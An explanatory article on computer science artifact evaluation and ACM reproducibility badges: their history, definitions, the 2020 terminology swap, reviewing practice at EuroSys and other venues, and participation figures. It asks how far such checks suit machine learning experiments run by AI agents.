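# Artifact Evaluation and Reproducibility Badges as a Check on Agent-Run Machine Learning Experiments

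## What are artifact evaluation and reproducibility badges?

Artifact evaluation is a check that many computer science conferences offer for accepted papers. Authors submit the code, data and scripts behind their results, a committee of volunteers tests them, and the conference prints a badge on each paper whose material passes. One badge means only that the material is in a public archive, another that the software runs, and another that somebody other than the authors obtained the paper's main results. Software engineering researchers set up the first such committee in 2011, and the practice has since spread to programming languages, security and other fields. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society behind many of these conferences, defines the badges that most of them use or adapt.

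Artifact evaluation developed around experiments that people ran. In an agent-run experiment, an AI agent writes the code for a machine learning experiment, runs it and reports the outcome, with little human involvement. The results table may then contain a number that no person saw the code produce. Re-running the experiment tests that result directly. Good laboratory practice (GLP), the set of rules for non-clinical safety studies that companies submit to regulators, instead builds trust by making named people answerable for the study through records, inspections and signatures, so the regulator has somebody to sanction. Which of these two checks is more workable for experiments that agents run?

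### What ordinary peer review leaves untested

ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) defines an artifact as a digital object that the authors created for use in a study or that the experiment generated. Its examples include software systems, scripts that run experiments, input datasets, raw data and the scripts that analyse it. For a machine learning paper, these would include the training code, configuration files, data, trained weights and logs. Some conferences use a broader definition. The *Call for Artifacts* (2025) for ACM CCS, a large security conference, also counts hardware, raw survey results and mechanized proofs.

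Referees usually judge a paper from the PDF alone. They decide whether the question matters and the method is sound, and take the numbers in the tables as given. Most conferences and publishers do not require authors to submit their data or systems, as a column in ACM Queue's *The Kollected Kode Vicious* points out. Krishnamurthi and Vitek (2015), in *The Real Software Crisis*, complained that their own field, programming languages, judged researchers on informal prose about software, and that such prose was "sometimes overly rosy". A good referee will catch an implausible number, or two numbers that disagree, but may not be able to tell a number the program produced from a typing error, a leftover from an older version of the code or an invention.

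At the 2011 meeting of ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, the organisers asked the programme committee whether examining the artifact would have helped with each of the 58 papers it had discussed. Krishnamurthi reports in *Artifact Evaluation for Software Conferences* that every reviewer thought it would have played a significant role for 29 of the papers. For only six did most reviewers see no use for it or no artifact to examine. He acknowledges that the votes may be a little high because he and the other organisers were in the room. One reviewer of a rejected paper commented that they had wanted the standard deviation, which the paper's data would have supplied.

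### From SIGMOD 2008 to the first committee

Three years earlier, in 2008, ACM's SIGMOD became the first database conference to offer to run submitters' programs against their data. The offer was voluntary and had no effect on acceptance, but authors who succeeded could say so in the published paper. Manolescu, Afanasiev and colleagues report in *The Repeatability Experiment of SIGMOD 2008* that 288 of the 436 submissions took part. A separate committee ran the programs, partly so that the outcome could not influence the acceptance decision and partly because code tends to reveal who wrote it.

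That committee repeated all the experiments of 29 of the 78 accepted papers, some of the experiments of 14, and none for 10. For another 24, the authors gave a reason for not taking part, such as confidential data, and for the remaining one they sent nothing. (These figures come from the report's chart. Its text counts 44 papers with at least some repeated experiments, one more than the chart.) The committee also tested 11 rejected papers, for a total of 64, and could repeat nothing for 11 of these. It lacked the hardware for three and the software for two, one system would not install, and five failed before their experiments finished. So in none of those 11 cases did the code run to the end and contradict the paper. The most common obstacle was code tied to its authors' own machines, with file paths and database credentials written into the scripts. Running times were also a problem, since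 some packages needed two or three hours and others more than 20 days.

One author objected to the whole exercise because his experiments were fully deterministic, so running them again would not show whether they were wrong. Manolescu and colleagues replied that they aimed only to establish that the code gives results similar to the published ones when another person runs it, not to declare experiments right or wrong. The reply is fair, but it concedes his point, since a program with a bug will produce the same wrong answer on anyone's computer.

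Asking groups for their code revealed problems before anyone ran anything. One group found a minor mistake in its own submission while taking part. Another had lost some of its code. A third had drawn random subsets from a large dataset without recording which documents they contained, so even that group could not have repeated the experiment. *SIGMOD 2009 RWE* describes the evaluation for the following year's conference, which covered only accepted papers but added a test of "workability", in which the committee ran experiments with parameters that the paper had not used.

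The artifact evaluation committee (AEC) in its present form dates from ESEC/FSE 2011, when Andreas Zeller, the programme chair, asked Carlo Ghezzi and Shriram Krishnamurthi to run one. They chose the word "artifact" because not everything worth checking is a program. Krishnamurthi (2012) writes that leaving artifacts unexamined permits sloppiness and, in extreme cases, dishonesty, and that it penalises people who take the trouble to build and test their ideas properly.

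The senior researchers Krishnamurthi and Ghezzi consulted were mostly in favour, but their worries shaped the design. Packaging code takes a lot of work, companies may not want to share it, and a group that releases a tool early lets its rivals build on it. Authors who fear a bad verdict might also avoid the conference. Krishnamurthi and Ghezzi therefore started the evaluation only after the paper decisions were out, kept the artifacts confidential, and let authors keep quiet about a negative outcome. They recruited PhD students and recent graduates because they thought junior people know current tools better and have more time to experiment with them.

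Of the 34 accepted papers, 14 came with an artifact, and the twelve-person committee found that seven of those met or exceeded expectations. Among the would-be participants, one dropped out because of a disk crash and another because they could not get permission from the lawyers in time. One artifact fell short because a student had sent the wrong version.

Reviewers had to judge whether the artifact met the expectations set by the paper, "no matter how low ...". A badly designed evaluation could pass if it was honestly packaged, because the committee checked how the material matched the paper and left the quality of the science for others to judge.

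Neither ESEC nor FSE repeated the process in this form in 2012. *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (Winter, Timperley and colleagues, 2022) records that Jan Vitek adopted it for ECOOP 2013, a programming conference, and that OOPSLA, another programming conference, printed the first badge the same year. The badge was a single seal for artifacts that were consistent, complete, well documented and easy to reuse. ACM later split it into separate badges. Combining the criteria was a problem because a research prototype may be hard to reuse but still work well for reproducing a result, as Beyer and Winter (2025) point out in *Artifact Evaluations for Stronger Research Results*.

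### Collberg and Proebsting try to build the code

Meanwhile, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting, two computer scientists at the University of Arizona, wanted to know how far an outsider could get without a committee in between. In 2012 they had read a security paper that they thought they could refute. They asked the authors for the prototype and got no reply. They then tried to rebuild it from the text, but found that the paper used a variable it never defined. When they filed a public-records request, the university replied that it could not locate a confirmed copy of the source code. They then requested the authors' emails, but gave up when the university demanded $2,263.66.

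The study that followed had two versions. In the first, *Measuring Reproducibility in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg, Proebsting and colleagues (2013) took 613 papers from eight ACM conferences and five journals, looked for the code, and wrote to authors when they could not find it. They gave a student 30 minutes to build each system. The researchers classed 515 of the papers as practical work backed by code, and got 102 systems to run.

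Other researchers disputed the failures. A volunteer recheck, *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”*, lists 34 systems that built on a second attempt after the study had marked them as failures, and two confirmed failures. Nobody had re-examined another 63, and a further 14 were under dispute. The volunteers chose which systems to recheck, so the ratio of 34 to two is weak evidence about the rest. Still, the results suggest that whether a system built within the half-hour limit depended on its packaging and the builder's patience as well as on whether the code worked.

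The published version, *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg and Proebsting, 2016), answers the criticism of time limits by also reporting results without one. Of the 601 papers it started from, 402 had results backed by code, according to *Repeatability and Benefaction in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg, Proebsting and Warren, 2015). The team obtained the code and built it within 30 minutes for 32.3% of the 402, or about 130 papers. The share rose to 48.3% when a second assistant took over the failures with no time limit, and to 54.0% when the team also counted systems whose authors said the code would build with reasonable effort. The lowest figure is the most relevant to artifact evaluation because Collberg and Proebsting meant it to model a reviewer who is short of time and cannot ask the author for help.

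The study measured what they called "weak repeatability", which required only that the code exist and build. No one compared its output with the published numbers, so the often-quoted percentages are not reproduction rates. A build test also can't show whether the published code is the version used for the paper. Of the 177 authors who answered a survey question about versions, 83.1% said the two were identical, apart from inconsequential bug fixes. Another 12.4% said they were not but that they could supply the right version, and 4.5% said the right version could not be made available.

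They argued that the root of the problem is sociological, because researchers get little professional credit for packaging their own work or checking anyone else's. Badges are meant to provide some of that credit. By January 2016, 19 computer science conferences had taken part in artifact evaluation.

### The five ACM badges

ACM's current policy, version 1.1, sorts five badges into three categories. Artifacts Available is a single badge, Artifacts Evaluated has two grades (Functional and Reusable), and Results Validated covers Results Reproduced and Results Replicated. The criteria below follow ETAPS, a group of European software conferences that bases its badges on version 1.1, and sysartifacts' *Badges*, a guide for systems conferences that quotes ACM's wording.

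Artifacts Available means that the authors have placed relevant material in a public archive, with a DOI (a permanent identifier) or a link and a unique identifier. The badge does not mean that reviewers ran the code or reproduced the results, according to the guidance on secartifacts for PETS 2026, a privacy conference. ETAPS requires only that the artifact be relevant to the paper and add something beyond its text. The artifact need not work, and even one that partly contradicts the paper can in principle qualify. Standards for what counts as an archive differ. Beyer and Winter accept repositories such as Zenodo and rule out GitHub, whereas the sysartifacts checklist calls for a public website and a specific version, such as a git commit.

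Artifacts Evaluated – Functional, or Artifacts Functional for short, is the first badge that requires a reviewer to try using the artifact. ACM requires the artifact to be documented, consistent, complete and exercisable, and to include evidence of verification and validation. "Documented" means that the artifact has an inventory and enough description for a stranger to use it. "Exercisable" means that the scripts and software execute and the data opens. Completeness is a matter of degree, since ETAPS asks for all relevant components only "as far as possible and reasonable". "Consistent" means that the artifact is relevant to the paper and contributes significantly to its main results, not that its output matches the published table. A paper can therefore hold this badge even if no reviewer has compared the artifact's output with the published numbers. The artifact can also stay private,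 so long as the committee had access to it.

The Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable badge has all the requirements of Functional, and the artifact must also be documented and structured well enough for other people to adapt it to new purposes. It must strictly follow the norms of its research community as well. The badge is a recommendation to researchers who need such a tool, but it gives no more evidence than Functional does that the paper's results hold up.

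The Results Reproduced badge is closest to what most people imagine a reproducibility check to be. It means that a person or team other than the authors has obtained the paper's main results in a later study, partly using the authors' artifacts. The new results must match the published ones within a tolerance acceptable for experiments of that type, and any differences must leave the main claims unchanged. The policy doesn't give a figure for the tolerance, so someone has to decide whether a two-point gap in accuracy is noise or a failure. The badge doesn't necessarily cover every result in the paper. Because the second team uses the first team's code, a flaw in that code can also affect the new results. The sysartifacts checklist tries to reduce this risk. Because "merely producing the right output is not enough", it requires authors to document their scripts so that researchers can see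 how each one corresponds to a claim.

Winter and colleagues say the community still debates whether a conference committee can award this badge. The words "in a subsequent study" suggest a separate piece of research, and ETAPS cautions its committees that they may not have time for one. In practice, many committees award the badge after reproducing the results themselves. The rules in sysartifacts' *Available Badges* require committee members to obtain the main results on the authors' setup or a comparable one, within the allowed tolerance. The "subsequent study" behind a recent conference paper's badge may therefore have consisted of a few volunteers following the authors' instructions before a deadline.

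Results Replicated, the most demanding badge, requires another team to obtain the main results without using anything the authors supplied. In computing, this usually means writing new software from the paper's description. A bug in the original code cannot affect the second result, but a mistake in the method both teams follow still can. An ordinary committee cannot award this badge because its work begins with the authors' artifacts.

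ACM treats the three categories as independent, so a paper may hold badges in one, two or all three, though it can hold only one of the two grades within Artifacts Evaluated. A dataset, for example, can be Available without having been evaluated. NDSS, a security conference, lets authors ask for Functional and Reproduced without Available. *The goals of artifact evaluation*, a blog post by a reviewer who has served on such committees since 2021, criticizes this arrangement. Only the reviewers see the artifact, so the value of the badges to readers depends entirely on how well those reviewers did their work. Some venues do make one badge depend on another. Under the sysartifacts rules just described, an artifact must be functional before its paper can earn Reproduced.

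### The swap of 2020

ACM swapped the meanings of two of its badges, which matters when reading badges on older papers. The National Information Standards Organization, an American standards body, had recommended that ACM align its vocabulary with the rest of science, and the ACM Publications Board voted to do so. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) dates the change to mid-May 2020.

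| Badge | Version 1.0 (issued until 14 May 2020) | Version 1.1 (issued since) |
|---|---|---|
| Results Reproduced | Another team, without the authors' artifacts | Another team, using the authors' artifacts in part |
| Results Replicated | Another team, using the authors' artifacts in part | Another team, without the authors' artifacts |

The changes are small on paper, and ACM called them "relatively minor", but they can lead readers to misread older badges. Two conferences on parallel programming and compilers, PPoPP 2020 and CGO 2020, issued Results Replicated badges. Both met in February 2020, when the badge still meant that reviewers had used the authors' code. Someone who looks up the current definition will wrongly conclude that an independent team rebuilt the system from scratch.

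To limit the confusion, ACM prints the version number on each badge and links it to the matching definitions. The archived page for version 1.0 is still a poor guide, because its list of terms pairs the old label for reproducibility, "different experimental setup", with a description of a team using the author's own artifacts. The badge definitions further down that page keep the old sense. Some writing from before the swap uses a third term, "repeatability". Krishnamurthi and Vitek, like the SIGMOD organisers, used it for what ACM now calls reproduction, while ACM reserves it for a team that repeats its own measurement.

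### Which conferences use which badges

Few conferences use all five. USENIX, an association that runs systems and security conferences, uses Available, Functional and Reproduced. USENIX's *WOOT '25 Call for Artifacts* (2025), for a workshop on offensive security, defines each in a single line. Its Functional badge requires that the committee could confirm the artifact's core functionality, which is less than ACM's five-part definition requires. For the larger USENIX Security conference of 2025, secartifacts' *Submission instructions* put Functional and Reproduced into a second, optional phase with a separate deadline, to give authors longer to prepare. CAV, a conference on computer-aided verification, chose a different three from ACM's list for 2025. CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* lists Available, Functional and Reusable, with no badge for results.

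| Venue | Available | Functional | Reusable | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2025 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| NDSS | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ACM CCS 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| CAV 2025 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| CHES 2024 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| CHES 2025 | yes | yes | no | no |

The biggest reversal was at CHES, a conference on cryptographic hardware. Its *Evaluation* page for 2024 introduced the same three badges as USENIX, each of them optional, but the Reproduced badge was gone a year later. The organisers gave no public reason. *The goals of artifact evaluation*, written by a reviewer, guesses that hardware was the cause, since CHES papers often depend on expensive or custom-built equipment that a volunteer can hardly recreate in the time available.

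The same reviewer does not much regret that CHES dropped its Reproduced badge. The reviewer argues that authors have limited effort to put into an artifact, so a conference that rewards exact reproduction gets artifacts built for little else. Some passed every listed check even though their code was undocumented and would be painful to reuse. CHES now asks its reviewers to imagine a first-year graduate student in 2030 whose supervisor wants the artifact changed to do something new. This is a sensible way to test a tool, but it does not check a paper's results. IACR's *Transactions on Cryptographic Hardware and Embedded Systems 2025* (2025) includes reusability in the criteria printed beside its badged papers, while ACM has a separate badge for it, so a "Functional" badge from CHES requires more than one from elsewhere. A 2025 CHES paper will also lack a Reproduced badge even if its code returns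 exactly the published numbers.

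## How deeply do reviewers check an artifact?

Conferences expect a reviewer to spend roughly five to twenty hours on an artifact. The reviewer installs the software, follows the authors' instructions, and runs the experiments they selected. Usually two or three other reviewers do the same, and the group decides on the badges together.

D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of the process in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*, drawing on their experience of chairing the evaluations. EuroSys, a computer systems conference, introduced artifact evaluation in 2021 and has kept it optional.

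### From submission to badge at EuroSys

Authors can submit an artifact once the conference has accepted their paper, and in recent years they have had about two weeks to do it. They choose which of the three badges to apply for (Available, Functional and Reproduced) and submit the paper, the packaged code and an artifact appendix. The appendix follows a fixed template. It describes the hardware and software the artifact needs, lists the main claims of the paper that the artifact supports, and explains how to run the experiment behind each claim and compare the output with the published result.

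In the 2022 EuroSys template, authors label each experiment with the time it will take, for example one human-hour and three compute-hours, and then write out the steps for preparing it, running it and interpreting the results. Reviewers therefore start from a work plan that the authors wrote.

Reviewers start with the "kick the tires" phase to find out whether they can evaluate the artifact. They check that they have suitable hardware, that they can log in to any remote machine, and that the instructions have no gaps. If something is wrong, they write to the authors anonymously through the submission website, and the chairs can move an artifact to another reviewer. In SIGOPS's *Artifact evaluation, present and future*, Solal Pirelli, who co-chaired the 2022 evaluation, gives failed installations and forgotten data files as typical problems. POPL, a programming languages conference, rejects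 an artifact that reviewers cannot download and install, but it does not hold errors against authors who fix them during this phase.

In the full evaluation, each reviewer works through the artifact independently and writes a review with a yes or no for each badge, plus reasons. For Results Reproduced, the reviewer also checks that the experiments in the appendix support the corresponding claims. Authors see each review as soon as the reviewer submits it. They can then repair the code or rewrite the appendix and try to change the reviewer's mind before the deadline. The chairs' report for EuroSys (2022) records 116 reviews and about 1,000 comments for 33 artifacts, or about 30 comments per artifact.

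The reviewers then confer until they agree on the badges, and may ask for further changes first. In 2022, one reviewer per artifact led this discussion and wrote a public summary. Finally, the authors deposit the artifact in an archive and obtain a DOI. D'Elia and colleagues saw several authors accidentally delete important scripts or data while tidying up for the archive, and it took a thorough reviewer to notice that the public version no longer matched the one the committee had tested.

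The organisers of these evaluations want artifacts to pass. POPL's stated target for 2024 was an acceptance rate near 100%, and according to SPLASH, the event that hosts OOPSLA, almost all artifacts there earn at least one badge. High pass rates may reflect authors fixing the problems reviewers find rather than lax reviewing, but they make a missing badge hard to interpret. ACM SIGMOD promises authors that it will never publish a failure, so a reader cannot tell whether a paper without a badge failed the evaluation or was never submitted for it.

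### How much time do reviewers have?

The EuroSys committee averaged 64 members over the five years. Artifacts received an average of three reviews, and each member generally reviewed one to three artifacts. Most members are graduate students or early-career researchers who nominated themselves. The 2025 committee was so large (98 people according to the text of the chairs' paper, 93 according to its table) that half served in the spring cycle and half in the fall. Only 11 members of the 2024 committee served again in 2025, so most reviewers were new to EuroSys.

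Over the same period, the time available for evaluation shrank by two-thirds.

| EuroSys edition | Days from artifact submission to decision | Of which "kick the tires" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60 (25 for revised papers) | no such phase |
| 2022 | 47 | 10 |
| 2023 spring | 44 | 14 |
| 2023 fall | 42 | 14 |
| 2024 spring | 43 | 5 |
| 2024 fall | 18 | 3 |
| 2025 spring | 19 | 7 |
| 2025 fall | 20 | 7 |

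In 2025, reviewers had only 12 or 13 days left after the first phase, and waiting for machines could use up the whole evaluation period. The *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (2025) warns that researchers sometimes wait a few weeks for popular hardware on CloudLab and Chameleon, two academic clouds that many committees rely on.

The chairs can't easily extend the evaluation. It starts when authors learn that their paper has been accepted and must end before they submit the final version, because the badge goes on the first page. D'Elia and colleagues suggest that authors start preparing their artifacts earlier, once their paper has passed the first round of rejections, but admit that some would then prepare artifacts for papers that are later rejected. The only lasting solution they see is to separate artifact evaluation from the deadline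 for final versions. SIGMOD already does this by inviting artifacts after authors have submitted their final papers. It announced the results for its 2025 papers in February 2026.

The best available figures for reviewers' working hours are the estimates that organisers give when recruiting them. These appear in the *Call for AEC Members* from each of EuroSys, ACM CAIS and NDSS, in sysartifacts' *Call for Evaluators* for the systems conference SOSP, and in *For Reviewers* from ASPLOS, a conference on computer architecture and systems.

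| Conference | Expected hours per artifact | Artifacts per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSys 2026 | 10–20 | 1–2 per round |
| ACM CAIS 2026 | 10–20 | 1–2 |
| NDSS 2027 | 10–15 | 2 in summer, 3 in fall |
| SOSP 2026 | about 5 | 2 |
| ASPLOS 2027 | roughly 3–8 (10–15 in total) | 2–3 per cycle |

These figures are forecasts rather than measurements, and a reviewer whose installation fails may spend much longer. They are still far more than the half hour that Collberg and Proebsting allowed for building a system. If three EuroSys reviewers each spend 10 to 20 hours, an artifact gets 30 to 60 hours of human attention, although all three may have to install the same software before they learn anything about the results.

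Long experiments don't fit this schedule well. POPL advises authors to keep installation to about half an hour and evaluation to a few hours. The privacy conference PETS and the security conference IEEE S&P accept scaled-down versions of long experiments. For a machine learning paper, this could mean training on a smaller dataset or for fewer steps. Some conferences also allow a screencast, a recorded video of the tool and its results, which reviewers watch without re-executing anything. SIGCOMM's call for artifacts allows one when an experiment needs more than 24 hours, and POPL suggests one for experiments that take days.

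### What the EuroSys chairs could not fix

D'Elia and colleagues list six recurring problems, including the short deadlines. The most serious for anyone relying on a badge is that authors decide which claims the reviewers will test. The committee usually awards badges after evaluating only some of a paper's experiments. ACM's wording permits this, since the Reproduced badge covers the "main results" without specifying who picks them. Several times, committee members asked authors why a seemingly important part of the paper was missing from the artifact. The chairs could only mediate, partly because they did not know the papers well enough to judge who was right.

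The referees who accepted the paper know which results persuaded them, but they normally don't tell the artifact reviewers. In 2022, the EuroSys call for artifacts promised a list of major claims from the programme committee for every accepted paper, but the artifact reviewers received lists for only some of the artifacts. They found the lists useful for deciding what to reproduce, but had trouble matching them to the claims in the appendix and the paper. D'Elia and colleagues propose adding a field to the referees' review form for the claims and core experiments that the artifact should support. The conference could later publish those expectations with the paper, along with the artifact reviewers' verdict on each.

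Some artifacts run only on the authors' own machines, so reviewers log in remotely to a computer that the authors control. The badge is the same whichever machine the reviewers use. D'Elia and colleagues say this remote access raises concerns about the objectivity and validity of the evaluation. They see the problem growing with machine learning research, because so many of its artifacts depend on powerful GPUs (the processors used to train models) that reviewers cannot get. Some institutions also forbid outside access to their machines. The 2022 chairs allowed reviewers to reproduce results on the authors' hardware but recommended reserving this for artifacts that strictly need it.

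The badge definitions also cause problems. Many venues, including EuroSys, require only a minimal working example for the Functional badge, although ACM's criteria include completeness. It is unclear whether good instructions for running the scripts make up for undocumented source code. D'Elia and colleagues call this a "hidden curriculum" that people learn only by going through several evaluations. EuroSys has tried to explain it with checklists for each badge, which reviewers liked. But some reviewers in 2022 still found the badges too "binary", especially Results Reproduced, because readers may take it to mean that every claim in the paper was fully reproduced.

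Another problem is that EuroSys appoints its artifact chairs for a single edition, and they leave no written record of how they handled difficult cases. To preserve this knowledge, NDSS and USENIX Security have chairs serve overlapping two-year terms, though this means more work for each chair. The last problem is that authors can withdraw an artifact after receiving the badge. One EuroSys author had an artifact removed from Zenodo, which most researchers treat as a permanent archive. D'Elia and colleagues would require approval from the chairs or steering committee before removal, and would strip the badges from papers whose authors delete artifacts without it.

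### How close do the numbers have to be?

Committees cannot require identical numbers. D'Elia and colleagues point out that two runs of the same program on the same hardware differ slightly, because even room temperature affects a processor's clock speed. Conferences differ in how they set the allowed difference between the original and reproduced results.

At POPL, authors propose how far reviewers' results may differ from the paper's. In the conference's sample wording, 970 of 1,031 benchmarks pass in the paper, but the authors warn that as few as 930 may pass in a virtual machine, because the program runs more slowly there and more benchmarks will time out. Reviewers then judge whether that allowance is reasonable. POPL also suggests that, after reading the paper but before installing anything, reviewers ask themselves what range of deviation they would accept. This is sensible because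 it is easy to find a gap acceptable after seeing it.

Under the PETS 2026 guidance on secartifacts, reviewers should generally treat a quantitative claim as reproducible if their result is within 5% of the paper's value. If something about the artifact makes that impossible, they should also consider whether the results agree qualitatively with the paper's claims.

SIGMOD reviewers check whether the "overall behavior" supports the paper's conclusions. They might check that one algorithm is still significantly faster than another, or that raising a parameter still slows the system down. They do not expect to match response times measured on different hardware, and SIGMOD sets no percentage for how closely results must match.

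The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose a machine learning paper reports an accuracy of 80.0% for a new method and 78.5% for the baseline, the older method it is meant to improve on. A reviewer re-runs the new method and gets 78.0%. Five per cent of 80.0 is 4.0, so the PETS tolerance allows any result from 76.0% to 84.0%, and this one passes. But it is half a point below the baseline. A reviewer who checked only the 5% tolerance would miss this, because the tolerance is 4 points either way and the paper's claim rests on a gap of 1.5 points.

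The outcome also depends on how the authors express the result. An accuracy of 80.0% is an error rate of 20.0%, and a 5% margin on either side of that runs from 19.0% to 21.0%. The re-run has an error rate of 22.0%, so the same experiment now fails.

SIGMOD's test is whether the new method still beats the old one, and on these figures it does not. For a fair check, the reviewer should also re-run the baseline, because a change of machine or random seed could shift both numbers. If the baseline scored 76.5 on the reviewer's set-up, the new method would keep its 1.5-point advantage. Even then, one run of each would be weak evidence if repeated runs typically vary by a point or more.

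SIGMOD's test also has a weakness, because a result can pass even when the measured effect is much smaller than the reported one. If a paper reports a tenfold speed-up and the reviewer measures a twofold one, the new algorithm is still significantly faster.

A PETS reviewer could catch the problem in the example, since the badge requires reviewers to reproduce the paper's main claims. But the guidance presents the qualitative test mainly as a fallback for results that miss the 5% mark, and its checklist accepts agreement that is quantitative "and/or" qualitative, so a reviewer could reasonably award the badge on the number alone. The decision depends largely on what the authors claimed in the appendix. A result of 78.0% is close enough to support a claim that the method reaches 80.0%, but not a claim that it beats the baseline by 1.5 points.

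### What do reviewers expect?

Much is left to reviewers' judgement, and a survey found that they did not share a standard. For *Community Expectations for Research Artifacts and Evaluation Processes*, Hermann, Winter and Siegmund (2020) contacted everyone who had served on the artifact committees of major software engineering and programming languages conferences since 2011. They contacted more than 1,000 people, and over 250 replied, according to TU Chemnitz's *How Science Becomes Even More Transparent*.

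Hermann and colleagues found no consensus on how good an artifact has to be. Some of the reviewers' expectations went beyond the calls for artifacts and the reviewing guidelines, so authors could not have known about them. Reviewers also used replication terms inconsistently and had expectations for particular types of artifact that the calls rarely mentioned. Hermann told the university that people disagreed even about the goal. Some wanted artifacts to make research more transparent, while others wanted artifacts that another group could build on.

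The survey is from 2020, two years before EuroSys introduced its checklists, and about three-quarters of the people contacted did not reply. But later accounts describe a similar situation. The *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility*, based on discussions among systems and high-performance computing researchers, describes artifact evaluation as still "in the process of being invented". It lists whether a reviewer should debug an artifact, improve it or merely evaluate it as an open question. Reviewers who debug may shape the artifact so much that they deserve credit for it, and the result may run for them but be of little use to the next person. *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) also reports that expectations about the depth of evaluation are unclear. It adds that, within the usual timelines, reviewers can struggle to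 establish how far an artifact supports a paper, even when the software is neatly packaged and the authors answer questions.

### Should reviewers verify results at all?

Many systems researchers think that committees should stop trying to verify papers' claims. In 2023, a panel at HotOS, a workshop on operating systems, discussed artifact evaluation with the audience. *HotOS XIX Panel Report* (De Viti, Pirelli and Anand, 2023) summarises the views on which participants converged. They thought the first priority should be making artifacts available and reusable. They also thought that verifying claims takes too much time from authors and reviewers, and most of the audience judged committees' current verification to be well below the required standard. Most attendees wondered whether conferences should drop the reproducibility badge altogether.

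Participants said that first- and second-year students can tell whether an artifact is available and works but may lack the expertise to test a result thoroughly. They also said that reviewers face no consequences for doing the job badly, and that doing it well takes a great deal of time and teaches them little. Yet MLSys, a conference on machine learning systems, invited even first-year PhD students to join its 2026 committee and assess reproducibility.

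Participants also questioned whether verification was needed. One argued that psychology adopted reproducibility checks after evidence of fraud, and most people in the room saw too little such evidence in computer science to justify checking every paper. One said "there is no reason for the AECs to be the police". At worst, they expected some sloppiness, for which a quick sanity check would be enough. They preferred to leave reproduction to later research and have committees check that an artifact provides what the paper promised, including its stated limits. For example, if a tool cannot analyse multithreaded programs, the paper should say so.

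Jan Jancar, the CHES reviewer who wrote *The goals of artifact evaluation*, likewise fears that reproducibility crowds out reusability. Winter and colleagues compared random samples of 100 artifacts that had passed evaluation and 100 others, and their results give this some support. README files averaged 1,389 words in the evaluated artifacts and 645 in the others, but a few of the others had much longer separate manuals and folders of examples. Winter and colleagues concluded that evaluated artifacts tend to have documentation suited to reproducing the paper, while some of the others are better documented for reuse. The comparison doesn't establish that evaluation caused the difference, because authors who plan to reuse their own tools may write more about them.

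Re-execution finds some of the mistakes that ordinary peer review misses. Pirelli reports that the 2022 evaluation at EuroSys uncovered bugs that forced small changes to some papers' results but did not overturn any of their claims. This evidence is modest, but readers would otherwise have had the wrong numbers. He also argues that committees should aim to validate a paper's major claims without requiring its exact figures to be reproduced. Still, even the EuroSys chairs would not make reproduction a condition of publication. They would eventually expect academic papers to come with available artifacts, and then functional ones, but they consider reproducibility too elusive to require of everyone.

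Jancar thinks that reviewers, in the time they have, are very unlikely to find a code bug or dataset error that invalidates the findings, and even less likely to catch an author who is faking the results. He is relying on experience and has no measured detection rate, but the procedure gives good reason to believe him. A reviewer runs a script and compares its output with a table in the paper. If the code accidentally tests a model on its own training data, every run will reproduce the inflated accuracy and match the paper, as will a script that just prints stored numbers.

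Reviewers would have to read the code to detect either fault, and some of the rules make it normal for an artifact to contain stored numbers. POPL advises authors to include pre-generated output files to save reviewers time. If authors applying for the Functional badge cannot share one stage of an experiment, PETS lets them replace it with a simplified version or dummy data and supply the stage's real output for later steps to use. Both arrangements are reasonable if the authors are honest, but they leave reviewers less to recompute.

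The HotOS participants could accept light checks because they trusted the researchers who had built the systems. Their argument is weaker for agent-run experiments, where perhaps no person has read the code before submission. The artifact reviewer may then be the first person to read it, with ten or twenty hours to install, run and understand it.

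## How many papers take part?

At conferences where artifact evaluation is voluntary, such as EuroSys and NDSS, roughly half of the accepted papers take part and about a quarter earn a Results Reproduced badge. USENIX Security made sharing compulsory in 2025 and nearly tripled its number of artifacts, but most of the increase came from papers that earned only the Available badge. Most large machine learning conferences have no artifact committee.

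The number of evaluated artifacts is growing. ReproDB, an open database of evaluation results collected from conference websites, listed 3,031 artifacts from 15 security and systems conferences in June 2026. An earlier version of its *Methodology* page counts 12 artifacts for 2017 and 488 for 2024. These totals rise whenever another conference sets up a committee, so the share of papers that take part is a better measure.

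### EuroSys, 2021 to 2025

D'Elia and colleagues give the counts for each year at EuroSys.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 38 | 45 | 54 | 71 | 85 | 293 |
| Artifacts submitted | 22 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 45 | 165 |
| Available badges | 21 | 33 | 31 | 32 | 44 | 161 |
| Functional badges | 18 | 27 | 24 | 25 | 42 | 136 |
| Reproduced badges | 14 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 21 | 75 |

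On average, 58% of accepted papers took part each year. The share peaked at 73% in 2022 and fell to 47% in 2024. Submissions doubled over the five years, but the conference grew slightly faster.

The chairs' paper gives two figures for the share of accepted papers whose results were reproduced, around 50% in its introduction and around 28% in its statistics section. The share calculated from the badge counts is 26% (75 of 293). The 28% is the average of the five yearly percentages, which gives the small early editions as much weight as the large recent ones. The 50% may be a mix-up with another measure, since 46% of accepted papers earned the Functional badge and 45% of submitted artifacts earned the Reproduced badge.

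The text makes a similar error about requests for the Reproduced badge. It says authors requested the badge for 47% of participating papers on average, but in the chairs' own table that is the share that received it. The table also lists the success rate of requests for each year, which implies that authors requested the badge for about 110 of the 165 artifacts and that about a third of those requests failed.

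In 2023, only eight artifacts earned the badge. D'Elia and colleagues describe this as a dip in applications and blame overly long experiments, scarce specialised hardware and poor packaging. But that year's 40% success rate implies about 20 requests, compared with about 26 the year before, so failed attempts explain more of the drop in badges than fewer applications do. An attempt can fail even when the result is correct, because a reviewer without the right hardware can't reproduce it.

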